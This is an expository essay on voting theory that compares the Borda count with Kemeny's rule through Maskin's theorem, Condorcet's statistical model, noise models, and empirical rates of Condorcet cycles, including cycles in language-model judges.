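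Arrow's condition lets a rule compare A with B using only each rater's order of the two. Maskin's weaker condition also lets the rule use how many options the rater places between them, but not which options these are, or whether the other options are above both A and B or below both. Plurality violates even this condition. If the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins, although no one ranked Rubio between Kasich and Trump.

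The number of options ranked between two others matters because it gives some information about how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows nothing about A, B and C, so a rater's three levels of satisfaction are equally likely to belong to them in any order. If the rater ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is the full distance between the rater's highest and lowest satisfaction. If C is above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. According to Maskin, this is the only comparison of gaps that rankings allow without further assumptions.

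His theorem shows that the Borda count is the only rule that ranks the options for every profile and satisfies the weakened condition, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, *continuity* and *ranking consistency*. Continuity means that a strict collective preference survives very small changes in the proportions of raters. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups have the same strict collective ranking, its top option also comes first when the groups combine.

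Ranking consistency is a much weaker condition than reinforcement, which Kemeny violates in Young's theorem. Maskin counts Kemeny among the many methods that satisfy ranking consistency. So although a supporter of Kemeny could answer Young by rejecting reinforcement, they must answer Maskin by rejecting the weakened independence condition.

Condorcet triplets enter the proof at the start. Consider only profiles made up of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

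1. If a third of the raters have each ranking, anonymity and neutrality force A and B to tie.
2. ABC and CAB both put A directly above B, so the weakened condition requires the rule to treat them alike when it compares A with B. A and B therefore tie whenever these two rankings together make up two thirds of the profile.
3. By positive responsiveness, A comes above B if the two rankings make up more than two thirds, and below B if they make up less.

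One BCA rater, who places C between B and A, thus offsets two raters who put A directly above B. The Borda count does the same, since a BCA rater gives B two points more than A, while each of the other two gives A one point more than B. In Profile Two (four ABC, three BCA, two CAB), the ABC and CAB raters make up exactly two thirds of the total, so A and B have to tie. They do tie under Borda, but Kemeny puts A above B.

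To cover all profiles of three options, Maskin adds the opposite triplet and two reversal pairs (ABC with CBA, and ACB with BCA), which makes four patterns. Any profile in which Borda ties A and B is a mixture of these patterns, once we move C from one end to the other in some rankings, which the weakened condition allows. A and B tie in each pattern, so by ranking consistency and continuity they also tie in the mixture. Maskin does not assume that triplets and reversal pairs cancel, but his proof uses their cancellation to derive the Borda count.

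Kemeny's supporters will object to the second step. Changing a rater's ranking from CAB to ABC weakens the majority for C over A. In a cycle, that majority is the only reason not to put A first, so they think it should matter. Maskin can correctly reply that C's position above or below both A and B is no evidence of how strongly the rater prefers A to B, but Kemeny's supporters are using it as evidence about C and A.

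Preventing spoilers doesn't settle whether cycles should cancel out either. Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that reverses the combined order of two others when it moves from last place in everyone's ranking to first place in some. If there are three options and everyone ranks C either first or last, then C has the same margin against A as against B, and no cycle can form. Kemeny's rule therefore keeps A and B in the order that the majority prefers, and C cannot be a spoiler in this sense. The case for Maskin's condition over Kemeny's rule depends instead on the idea that a rule should measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by counting the options ranked between them.

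The theorem also assumes a continuum of raters, so that any proportions are possible. We don't yet know how far it extends to a finite number of raters.

### A reversal pair as evidence for a compromise

Borda and Kemeny both satisfy NRR, but the objection that ABC and CBA together support B as a compromise has some force. Suppose 51 raters rank the options ABC and 50 rank them CBA. Under either method, 50 pairs of opposite rankings cancel, leaving one ABC ranking. A therefore wins, even though 50 of the 101 raters put A last and nobody puts B last.

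Whether B would be the better choice depends on how much the raters like it. Let each rater get 10 units of satisfaction from their first choice, 0 from their last and $v$ from B. The totals are

$$A: 51 \times 10 = 510, \qquad B: 101v.$$

B is better for the group as a whole if $v$ is more than about 5.05, slightly over halfway from worst to best. We can't tell from the rankings whether it is, because that depends on whether the gap between first and second place is smaller than the gap between second and third, which Maskin's observer cannot compare. But we often know more than that observer. If the raters only put an option last when they find it unacceptable, $v$ is probably high, and applying NRR discards real support for the compromise.

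NCR does better on this test. If $v$ is about the same for all three raters, each option in a triplet gets a total of about $10 + v + 0$, whatever $v$ is. Someone who wants to maximize total satisfaction therefore has a better reason to remove triplets than reversal pairs. Someone who cares about pairwise majorities has a better reason to remove reversal pairs.

A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government lists compromise among the principles behind Condorcet voting. Condorcet voting can elect a middle option that very few people rank first. With 50 ABC raters, 50 CBA raters and one BAC rater, B beats each rival by 51 to 50. The BAC rater decides the result because the other hundred rankings cancel out. If that rater's ranking were ABC, A would win.

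### Added options and reversed rankings

Removing C from Profile One changes Borda's winner from B to A, and adding candidates can also change the result. Without D, E and F, the thirty voters in Saari's six-candidate example would form ten triplets, and A, B and C would tie under Borda. With all six candidates, C wins because every voter ranks D, E and F directly below C. Adding D, E and F also changes Kemeny's result from a three-way tie to a win for B, but Split Cycle leaves A, B and C undefeated in both cases.

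The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, doesn't see this as a fatal defect and thinks that anyone who does is assuming that majority preferences should decide. He treats the Borda count as a rough measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another, based on the number of options ranked between them. A longer list makes the measure finer, so it is natural for new options to change the result.

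His defence works if the added options differ enough to reveal something about the raters' preferences. If D, E and F are instead slightly altered copies of C, the ten voters with the ranking CDEFAB seem to prefer C to B much more strongly than before, but only because somebody added the copies. Dummett proposed remedies for this problem.

Raters can exploit the same feature by moving an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose 45 raters rank the options ABC and 55 rank them BAC, so B has 155 Borda points, A has 145 and C has none. If 11 of the 45 submit ACB instead, B drops to 144 points and A wins, even though 55 of the 100 raters put B first. Any Condorcet method would still choose B.

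But Condorcet methods can reward a rater for submitting their ranking in reverse, which misstates every pairwise preference. Peters (2017), in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox*, proves that with four or more options, any method that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give a rater a result they like better if they do this.

One of the profiles in Peters's proof has 15 raters: three rank the options ABDC, three BDCA, four CABD, two DCAB and three DCBA. Kemeny's best ranking is DCAB, so D wins. If one of the CABD raters submits DBAC instead, Kemeny's best ranking becomes BDCA and B wins. The rater prefers B to D, so they get a better result by reversing their whole ranking. Under Borda, the same switch would change the winner from C, the rater's first choice, to D, their last choice.

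Borda and all other scoring rules are immune to this paradox. When a rater reverses their ranking, no option gains points relative to one they like less, so nothing they prefer to the option that wins when they rank honestly can beat it.

The paradox is unavoidable for any odd number of raters that is 15 or more and any even number that is 24 or more. Peters proved this for 15 and 24 raters with a computer program that tests logical formulas, then used reversal pairs to extend the result to larger groups. Because these pairs leave the margins unchanged, a Condorcet method that avoided the paradox with 17 raters could be turned into one that avoids it with 15. For exactly four options, Peters also found Condorcet methods that avoid the paradox with 13 and with 22 raters. With three options, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order avoids it for any number of raters.

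An honest rater should find it disturbing that the opposite ranking could have served them better. But the theorem proves only that such profiles exist, not that they are common. A rater would need to know a good deal about everybody else's ranking to take advantage of one, whereas the 11 raters who moved C above B needed to know only that B was A's main rival. Saari reports that Borda is less open to successful manipulation than any other scoring rule, but this comparison doesn't include Condorcet methods.

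## Does the answer change if the raters are estimating a fact?

Saari and Risse mostly treat a ranking as a report of what somebody wants, but a ranking can also be a guess about a fact. If nine doctors rank three drugs by how many patients each will cure, there is a correct ranking. Whether a triplet cancels out is then a statistical question.

### Preferences and estimates

Young (1994) calls the two views of voting "relativist" and "rationalist" in *Optimal Group Decisions*. On the relativist view, people disagree because they want different things, and a vote should find a fair compromise. On the rationalist view, which he ascribes to the eighteenth-century founders of the field, people disagree because some of them are mistaken, and a vote should find the truth. One of his examples is the US Federal Reserve Board, whose members may all want the highest long-run growth but disagree about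 whether raising or lowering interest rates will achieve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ballot may express a personal preference or a judgement of the candidates' relative strengths. The two kinds of ballot can look the same, so we have to know what question the raters were answering to tell them apart. A doctor who cares about side effects might rank the same drugs differently when asked "Which drug would you rather take?" than when asked "Which drug cures more patients?"

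### Condorcet's model

Condorcet assumed that there is a correct ranking. For any two options, each rater picks the better one with probability $p$, which is above one half and the same for every rater and every pair. All judgements are independent.

With two options, this model supports majority rule. In Young's example, voters who are right 60% of the time cast 55 votes for A and 45 for B. This result is $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$ times as probable if A is better than if B is better. By Condorcet's jury theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows if each voter's probability $p$ of being right is above one half, and 0 if $p$ is below one half.

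The same reasoning works for whole rankings. Let $M$ be the total number of pairwise judgements and $K(R)$ the number that agree with the ranking $R$. If $R$ is correct, the probability of the raters' judgements is

$$p^{K(R)}(1-p)^{M-K(R)} = (1-p)^M \, r^{K(R)}, \qquad r = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Since $r$ is greater than 1, this is largest for the ranking with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. We don't need to know $p$ to find it.

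Condorcet solved the problem for three options but became confused with four or more. Young (1988) first solved the general case in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

Young's 1994 paper applies the method to one of Condorcet's cycles, with sixty voters and an invented story about crime policy. The voters judge whether hiring more police (A), longer prison sentences (B) or training for ex-convicts (C) reduces crime most per dollar. The majorities are 33 to 27 for A over B, 42 to 18 for B over C, and 35 to 25 for C over A. The ranking BCA agrees with 104 of the 180 judgements and ABC with 100, so the votes are $r^4$ times as probable under BCA as under ABC, or about five times if $p$ is 0.6. As in Profile Two, the method overrides the smallest majority in the cycle, here the one for A over B.

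A rater who judges every pair independently will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is not a ranking. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes the usual fix, called *Mallows' model*, in which a rater whose judgements form a cycle starts again. The chance of having to start again is the same whichever ranking is correct, so restarting doesn't affect which ranking is most likely.

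### What a triplet tells us

Each of the triplet's own rankings agrees with five of its nine judgements, and each reverse ranking agrees with four. The triplet is therefore $r$ times as probable if ABC is correct as if CBA is. When $p = 0.6$, $r$ is 1.5, so the triplet is weak evidence for ABC over CBA. Removing the triplet discards that evidence, so the neutral Condorcet requirement (NCR) fails in this model.

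The neutral reversal requirement (NRR) holds because every possible ranking agrees with exactly three of the six judgements in a reversal pair, which makes the pair equally probable whichever ranking is true. The same is true of any balanced set, because every ranking agrees with half of its judgements.

However, the triplet does not favour any option as the *best*. A is best if the correct ranking is ABC or ACB, and the likelihoods of these are proportional to $r^5$ and $r^4$. B and C each have the same two likelihoods. A group that only wants to find the best option still can't assume it is safe to remove triplets, because a triplet is also evidence about which option comes second, and this can matter once there are other raters.

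### The most likely best option in Profile One

In Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA, two CAB), the six rankings have these agreement counts:

| ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Suppose that all six rankings were equally likely before anyone voted. To get the probability that an option is best, we add up the likelihoods of the two rankings that put it first:

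$$A: r^{17} + r^{12}, \qquad B: r^{16} + r^{15}, \qquad C: r^{11} + r^{10}.$$

A's total exceeds B's when $r^5 + 1 > r^4 + r^3$. This rearranges to

$$(r-1)(r+1)(r^3 - r^2 - 1) > 0,$$

which holds for $r$ above about 1.466, or $p$ above about 0.594. Below that, B is more likely to be the best option.

| Accuracy $p$ | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
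| 0.60 | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.70 | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 89.0% | 11.0% | under 0.1% |

ABC is the most likely ranking at every level of accuracy. But the other ranking that puts A first, ACB, fits the votes badly, while both rankings that put B first fit fairly well. If the raters are not very accurate, the two rankings with B first are together more likely than ABC.

Condorcet believed that an option that beats every other is the most likely to be best. Young points out that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. A is the Condorcet winner in Profile One, yet with $p = 0.55$, B is more likely to be best.

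Without the two triplets, the rankings are ABC, BAC and BAC, and the totals are $r^7 + r^4$ for A and $r^8 + r^5$ for B. B is therefore $r$ times as likely as A to be best, however accurate the raters are. So adding two triplets that favour nobody on their own can change the answer from B to A. This happens because the other three raters all put C last. If A is best, the triplets are evidence that B is second and C last, which fits the other three rankings. If B is best, the triplets are evidence that C is second, which doesn't fit.

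### Why Borda suits weak raters and Kemeny strong ones

If $p$ is only just above one half, then $r = 1 + \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and $r^K$ is roughly $1 + \varepsilon K$. The probability that X is best then depends on the sum of the agreement counts of all rankings with X at the top. Each of these rankings includes all of X's pairwise votes, which add up to the Borda score $b(X)$. Any pair that doesn't involve X appears in one order in half of the rankings and in the other order in the rest, so it adds the same amount to every option's sum. With three options and nine raters, the sum is $2b(X) + 9$:

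$$A: 17 + 12 = 29, \qquad B: 16 + 15 = 31, \qquad C: 11 + 10 = 21.$$

The Borda winner is therefore the option most likely to be best. If $r$ is large, the highest power outweighs all the others, and the option most likely to be best is the one at the top of the Kemeny ranking.

The more raters there are, the weaker they have to be for Borda to be better at finding the best option. With ninety raters in the same proportions as in Profile One, every exponent is ten times as large, and the threshold falls from 0.594 to about 0.51. Borda's advantage is therefore mostly limited to small groups of poor judges.

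Risse cites both statistical results and takes them to favour neither method, since Condorcet's concerns the right ranking and Borda's the right option. That is fair if it is left open which of the two the group needs. But a group that wants the best option, and knows roughly how accurate its members are, can calculate which option is most likely to be best. It could estimate $p$ from earlier questions whose answers are now known. The votes themselves are less useful for estimating $p$. In Profile One, the raters agree with ABC on 17 of 27 judgements, or 63%, but 27 judgements are too few to tell 0.63 from 0.59, and choosing the ranking that best fits the votes inflates the figure.

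### When distant options are easier to tell apart

The assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair is doubtful, because it should usually be easier to tell the best option from the worst than from the second best.

Suppose raters have odds $r$ of correctly ordering two neighbours in the correct ranking, and higher odds $t$ of correctly ordering its first and last options. In Profile One, the likelihood of ABC is proportional to $r^{12}t^5$ and that of BAC to $r^9t^7$, so BAC is more likely if $t^2 > r^3$. If the raters are right about neighbours 60% of the time, BAC becomes the most likely ranking when they are right about the first and last options more than about 65% of the time.

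The triplet is no evidence at all in the special case where the odds are $r$ for neighbours, $r^2$ for options two places apart, $r^3$ for three places apart, and so on. It agrees with ABC on four judgements about neighbours and one about the first and last options, which gives $r^4 \times r^2 = r^6$. It agrees with CBA on two judgements about neighbours and two about the first and last, which also gives $r^2 \times r^4 = r^6$.

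The most likely ranking in this case is always the Borda ranking. If $\mathrm{pos}_R(X)$ is the place of X in the ranking $R$, the exponent of $r$ works out as

$$\text{constant} - \sum_X \mathrm{pos}_R(X)\, b(X),$$

which is largest when the options with the highest Borda scores have the earliest places. This is true for any number of options and for raters of any accuracy above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, mention models in which accuracy increases with distance and say that none of the resulting rules is in common use, but the Borda ranking is an exception.

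NCR therefore assumes that raters' odds of judging a pair correctly grow with distance in this particular way. It is wrong if raters find all pairs equally hard. Someone with enough data on past mistakes could test which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Which methods have a noise model?

Conitzer and Sandholm instead start with a voting method and ask whether any *noise model* would make its result the most likely truth. A noise model gives the probability that a rater submits each possible ranking, given the correct outcome. They require raters to be independent and to have the same probabilities. Without independence the question is trivial, because we could assign zero probability to every profile on which the method gives the wrong outcome.

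Every positional scoring rule picks the option most likely to be best under some noise model. For Borda with three options, suppose a rater puts the best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7, and orders the other two at random. Each Borda point then doubles an option's likelihood. B has 11 points in Profile One and A has 10, so B is twice as likely as A to be best. A factor larger than two describes more accurate raters but gives the same winner. Borda can therefore suit accurate raters as well as weak ones if they make this kind of mistake.

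Other scoring rules correspond to different assumptions about the mistakes raters make, and some of these assumptions undermine NRR. Plurality's noise model assumes that raters tend to put the best option first, but when they fail, they are as likely to put it last as second. The reversal pair ABC and CBA is then evidence against B, since neither rater put it first. The *veto* rule gives a point for every place except last. Its noise model assumes that raters may miss the best option but seldom put it last, so the same pair is evidence for B, which neither rater put last. The objection that opposite rankings support a compromise therefore has a version for factual questions, and it could well apply to raters who are good at spotting bad options.

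To show that a method has no noise model, Conitzer and Sandholm use a simple test. If an outcome is the most likely one given one group's votes, and also given another group's, it must be the most likely given both, because the likelihoods multiply. A method that gives two groups the same outcome and the combined group a different one therefore fails. Their example for the single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, has two groups of 13:

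| Ranking | First group | Second group | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ACB | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| CAB | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In the first group, C is eliminated and its three votes move to A, which beats B by 7 to 6. In the second group, B is eliminated and A beats C by 7 to 6. In the combined group, A has eight first places and B and C have nine each, so A is eliminated first.

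When used to choose a single winner, Kemeny fails the same test in Profile One, where it also violated Young's reinforcement condition. No noise model of this type makes Kemeny's top-ranked option the most likely best option in every profile.

| Method | Noise model for the best option | Noise model for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes |
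| STV | No | Yes, if the number of raters is limited |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs | No | No |

*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, establishes the limit on STV. It proves that a neutral method for choosing rankings has a noise model exactly when it works by adding up scores. In such a method, each rater gives every possible collective ranking some number of points, and the ranking with the most points wins. The points are the logarithms of the probabilities in the noise model. STV would need some probabilities to be infinitely smaller than others. A noise model can only approximate this, although the probabilities can be made small enough for any fixed number of raters.

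Conitzer and Sandholm consider methods with a noise model more natural, at least for combining information. Caragiannis and colleagues think this standard is too strict, since only one method returns the most likely truth under each noise model, and choosing a rule involves many other considerations. They ask instead how many raters a method needs to recover the correct ranking with high probability. In Mallows' model, Kemeny needs the fewest. But the number grows only logarithmically with the number of options for any method that, like Ranked Pairs, returns the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. For plurality, which uses only first places, it grows exponentially. So in practice, lacking a noise model is a much smaller defect than using only first places.

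With enough raters, Borda and Kemeny also agree in Condorcet's model, because both find the whole correct ranking. Every majority is then almost certain to be correct, in which case there are no cycles. An option in place $k$ of the correct ranking gets an average of $(n-k)p + (k-1)(1-p)$ Borda points from each rater, which falls by $2p - 1$ with each place.

A cycle that persists in a large group is a reason to doubt the model. Suppose that 3,000 raters divide equally between ABC, BCA and CAB. Whichever ranking is correct, at least 2,000 raters must be wrong about the same pair, which is practically impossible if they judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The raters are far more likely to share a source of error or to want different things. In either case, we have no reason to treat the Kemeny ranking as the most likely truth.

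### If the options differ only in value

When there is no fact to find, $p$ has no meaning, since nobody is right or wrong. Young thinks the Kemeny rule is still the best choice, because it gives the *median* ranking, the one with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings. He compares it with the *mean*, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances. His example has 41 voters: 21 ABC, 5 BCA, 4 CAB and 11 CBA. The median is ABC, which more than half the voters submitted. The mean is BAC, because squaring gives extra weight to the 11 voters whose ranking is furthest from ABC. Young finds it unreasonable that their support for C should help B against A.

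This is a good argument for the median over the mean, but it assumes that a compromise should be a ranking close to the raters' own. Statisticians like the median partly because extreme observations are often errors. The 11 CBA voters have made no error, so it is less obvious why a compromise should limit their influence. The example also gives no reason to prefer Kemeny to Borda, since both rank the options ABC.

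The main alternative is to maximize the raters' total satisfaction. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* judges voting methods this way and finds that scoring rules are central. Suppose, for example, that each rater's satisfaction with each of three options is an independent random number between 0 and 1. On average, the first choice is then worth 3/4, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4. The steps between them are equal, so the option with the highest expected total is the Borda winner. In Profile One, B's expected total is 5 and A's is 4.75. If satisfaction has some other distribution, the steps may be unequal, in which case a different scoring rule is best. Triplets cancel either way, but reversal pairs cancel only if the steps are equal.

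*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) reports a theorem that a voting rule maximizes total utility for some utility function if and only if it gives the most likely truth for some noise model. The logarithm of a probability can serve as a utility, so adding utilities is the same as adding log probabilities. We can therefore keep using a formula without assuming a correct answer, but we can then no longer check it by comparing old judgements with the results, as we could with a noise model. A distance between rankings, or an assumed scale of satisfaction, partly expresses a view about what a fair compromise is.

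People who are trying to find the best way to reach a shared goal also have little reason to misreport their judgements, unlike people with conflicting interests. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia therefore think that resistance to manipulation deserves close attention when a vote is meant to reach a compromise.

Many real questions combine fact and value. Young's crime example has a correct answer only because he stipulates that the voters are judging the reduction in crime per dollar. Real voters would also disagree about how much punishment is just, and their rankings would reflect both disagreements. A group that asked about effectiveness and justice separately could treat the answers about effectiveness as estimates and seek a compromise on justice.

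## How often do cycles occur, and where do they come from?

The dispute about triplets only matters in practice if cycles occur. The right response to a cycle depends on its cause, since real disagreement, careless raters and a small sample can all produce one.

### Random rankings

Suppose three raters each choose one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, which gives $6^3 = 216$ equally likely profiles. In the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, each preference needs at least two supporters, so the raters must supply six supporting judgements between them. A transitive ranking can supply only two. The rankings therefore have to be ABC, BCA and CAB, which the raters can share out in six ways. The opposite cycle adds six more profiles:

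$$\frac{6 + 6}{216} \approx 5.6\%.$$

With three raters, every cycle is also a forced tie. In larger groups the two come apart. Forced ties become very rare, but the chance of a cycle rises to 8.7% with 101 raters and approaches

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 8.8\%.$$

The arcsine appears because the three margins are close to normally distributed in a large group. Any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, since a rater who puts A above B has a one-in-three chance of putting B above C.

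Adding options has a much larger effect than adding raters. In simulations with 25 raters who rank at random, the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner rises as follows:

| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

With four or more options, there can also be a cycle among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is higher still. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with at least three raters and $n$ options, this chance is at least

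$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. It therefore approaches certainty as the number of *options* grows.

If rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Suppose we divide $n$ options into separate groups of three. The order within one group is independent of the order within any other, so with three raters, the chance that no group has a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore over 43% with 30 options and over 99% with 300, even without counting cycles that span several groups.

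*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the theorem as if the number of raters had to grow. That would be a different claim, and it would be false, because with three options and random rankings, the chance of a cycle stays below 9% however many raters there are.

Liu and colleagues also prove the result for the *Luce model*, in which each option has a weight and each rater ranks the options from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights all differ and the number of options is fixed, adding raters makes cycles disappear, because majorities in a large group follow the order of the weights.

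The theorem requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds, so as options are added, more of them must have nearly equal weights, and such options easily form cycles. A cycle among three similar answers out of 300 may not matter much to someone looking for a good one. But Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero, although more slowly, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three raters.

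### Why people are less cyclic than random rankings

Random rankings are a poor model of people because they assume that a group has no shared opinions. Every expected margin is then zero, and chance alone decides each majority. Even a little agreement can make cycles much rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,001 raters have the ranking ABC and the other 901 choose a ranking at random. The expected margin of A over C is 100, while chance typically moves it by only about 30. The probability of a cycle falls from almost 8.8% to about 0.04%.

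People's rankings may also share a structure that rules out cycles. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each rater likes options less the further they lie from the rater's favourite in either direction. If A, B and C lie on the line in that order, nobody puts B last. This excludes the rankings ACB and CAB, and each of the two possible triplets contains one of these rankings.

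In the general proof, an odd number of raters are ordered by the position of their favourite option, and X is the middle rater's favourite. The middle rater and everyone to the left form a majority that prefers X to any option on its right. Likewise, the middle rater and everyone to the right form a majority that prefers X to any option on its left, so X is the Condorcet winner. Since this works for any subset of the options, no cycle can form. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that with an even number of raters, at least one option is always unbeaten.

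Profiles One and Two both break the condition, because each option is last for some rater. Real preferences rarely fit a single line exactly, and the guarantee no longer holds if several independent issues matter. But an approximate fit can still make cycles unlikely.

### Elections and polls

The largest recent study of national elections found almost no cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) analysed surveys of 424,413 people after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, which Barbaro and Kurella converted into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did.

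To check whether the Peruvian cycle was an accident of sampling, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples at random from the same respondents. In 73.9% of these samples, the majority preferences formed a transitive ranking. The cycle disappeared after they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. In four other elections, they found cycles below the Condorcet winner.

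These results come from surveys rather than ballots, and they depend on how one treats ties and missing ratings. Barbaro and Kurella placed unrated parties last, but giving them a median rating instead barely changed how often cycles occurred. Desai and Kalandrakis, whom they cite, studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no Condorcet winner, meaning a party that strictly beats all the others. Every election had at least one unbeaten party, so the lack of a Condorcet winner is weak evidence of a cycle.

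Ranked ballots give similar results. A database of 189 American ranked-ballot elections from 2004 to 2022 contains only one cycle, in a close race for the Minneapolis City Council in 2021. Of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ballots of the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation, 0.7% had a cycle. These contests had at least 350 voters each. Smaller groups produce cycles more often. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

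The frequency of cycles also depends on what is being voted on, so low rates in national politics don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. In the datasets that *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) brings together, 86% of elections have a strict Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that is unbeaten but tied with at least one other. For rankings of cities, the figures are 37% and 28%. In the remaining cases, over a third, every option loses to another.

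### Language models as judges

A *language model* is a computer system that generates text. It can also act as a rater by reading two answers to the same instruction and choosing the better one. Developers use such *model judges* to compare other models because human ratings are expensive.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges are consistent. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. Xu and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results. They then counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among the answers of models A, B and C violated transitivity.

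| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate regardless of the quality of the models being compared. On over 96% of instructions, its choice in at least one comparison depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo did much better and had the most trouble with models of similar quality. It still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers didn't affect its choices.

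After Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared. But the rankings still changed with the choice of baseline. When they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of the models. Cyclic preferences may not explain all of this disagreement, since models of similar quality can also swap places because of chance differences in a limited set of instructions.

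Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted the results with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option one score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores. The resulting ranking had a Kendall rank correlation of 86.3% with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The correlation was lower, at 82.1%, for AlpacaEval, which compares models with a fixed baseline.

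Later measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports lower overall rates for four other judges, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples, but each judge produced at least one cycle on 33% to 50% of the documents. On the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's triples were cyclic, which is no better than choosing at random, so a judge with a low average rate can still be unreliable on a few inputs.

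Published rates differ in what they count. The non-transitivity ratio in *TrustJudge* (2025) counts cycles and also cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that often declares ties could therefore have a high ratio without ever producing a cycle. Still, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from the literature that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

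Comparable rates for human annotators are hard to find. Measuring a cycle rate requires three answers to the same prompt and judgements on all three pairs, which the usual datasets don't contain. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes these data as a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators.

Dong and colleagues took a less direct approach, measuring how badly a single score per option fits the raters' pooled preferences in three datasets of real preferences. The misfit grew as they described the options in more detail. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. If the description is too coarse to distinguish the first from the third, the cycle is hidden. The number of cycles in a dataset therefore depends partly on which responses an analyst treats as the same option.

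### Different raters behind the same margins

Suppose separate groups of 300 raters judge the three pairs. In the first group, 200 prefer A to B. In the second, 200 prefer B to C, and in the third, 200 prefer C to A. At least three kinds of population could produce these results:

| Population | Raters who give cyclic answers if asked about all three pairs | Of these, raters who repeat the same cycle when asked again |
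|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | None | – |
| One third always cyclic; the rest split equally between ABC and CBA | 33% | 100% |
| Each rater answers every question afresh, with a 2/3 chance of following the cycle | 33% | 27% |

The first population consists of consistent raters who disagree with each other. The second includes raters with stable cyclic preferences, like those in Saari's argument. In the third, every rater is unreliable. All three populations give a two-thirds majority on every pair, so no number of isolated comparisons can distinguish them.

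If each rater judges all three pairs, the first population can be identified because none of its raters gives cyclic answers. The other two still look alike, since the chance of a cycle in the third is $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$. Asking the same raters again separates them, because raters with stable cyclic preferences repeat their cycle and most of the unreliable ones don't. If the raters are people, enough time should pass between rounds that they can't rely on remembering their earlier answers.

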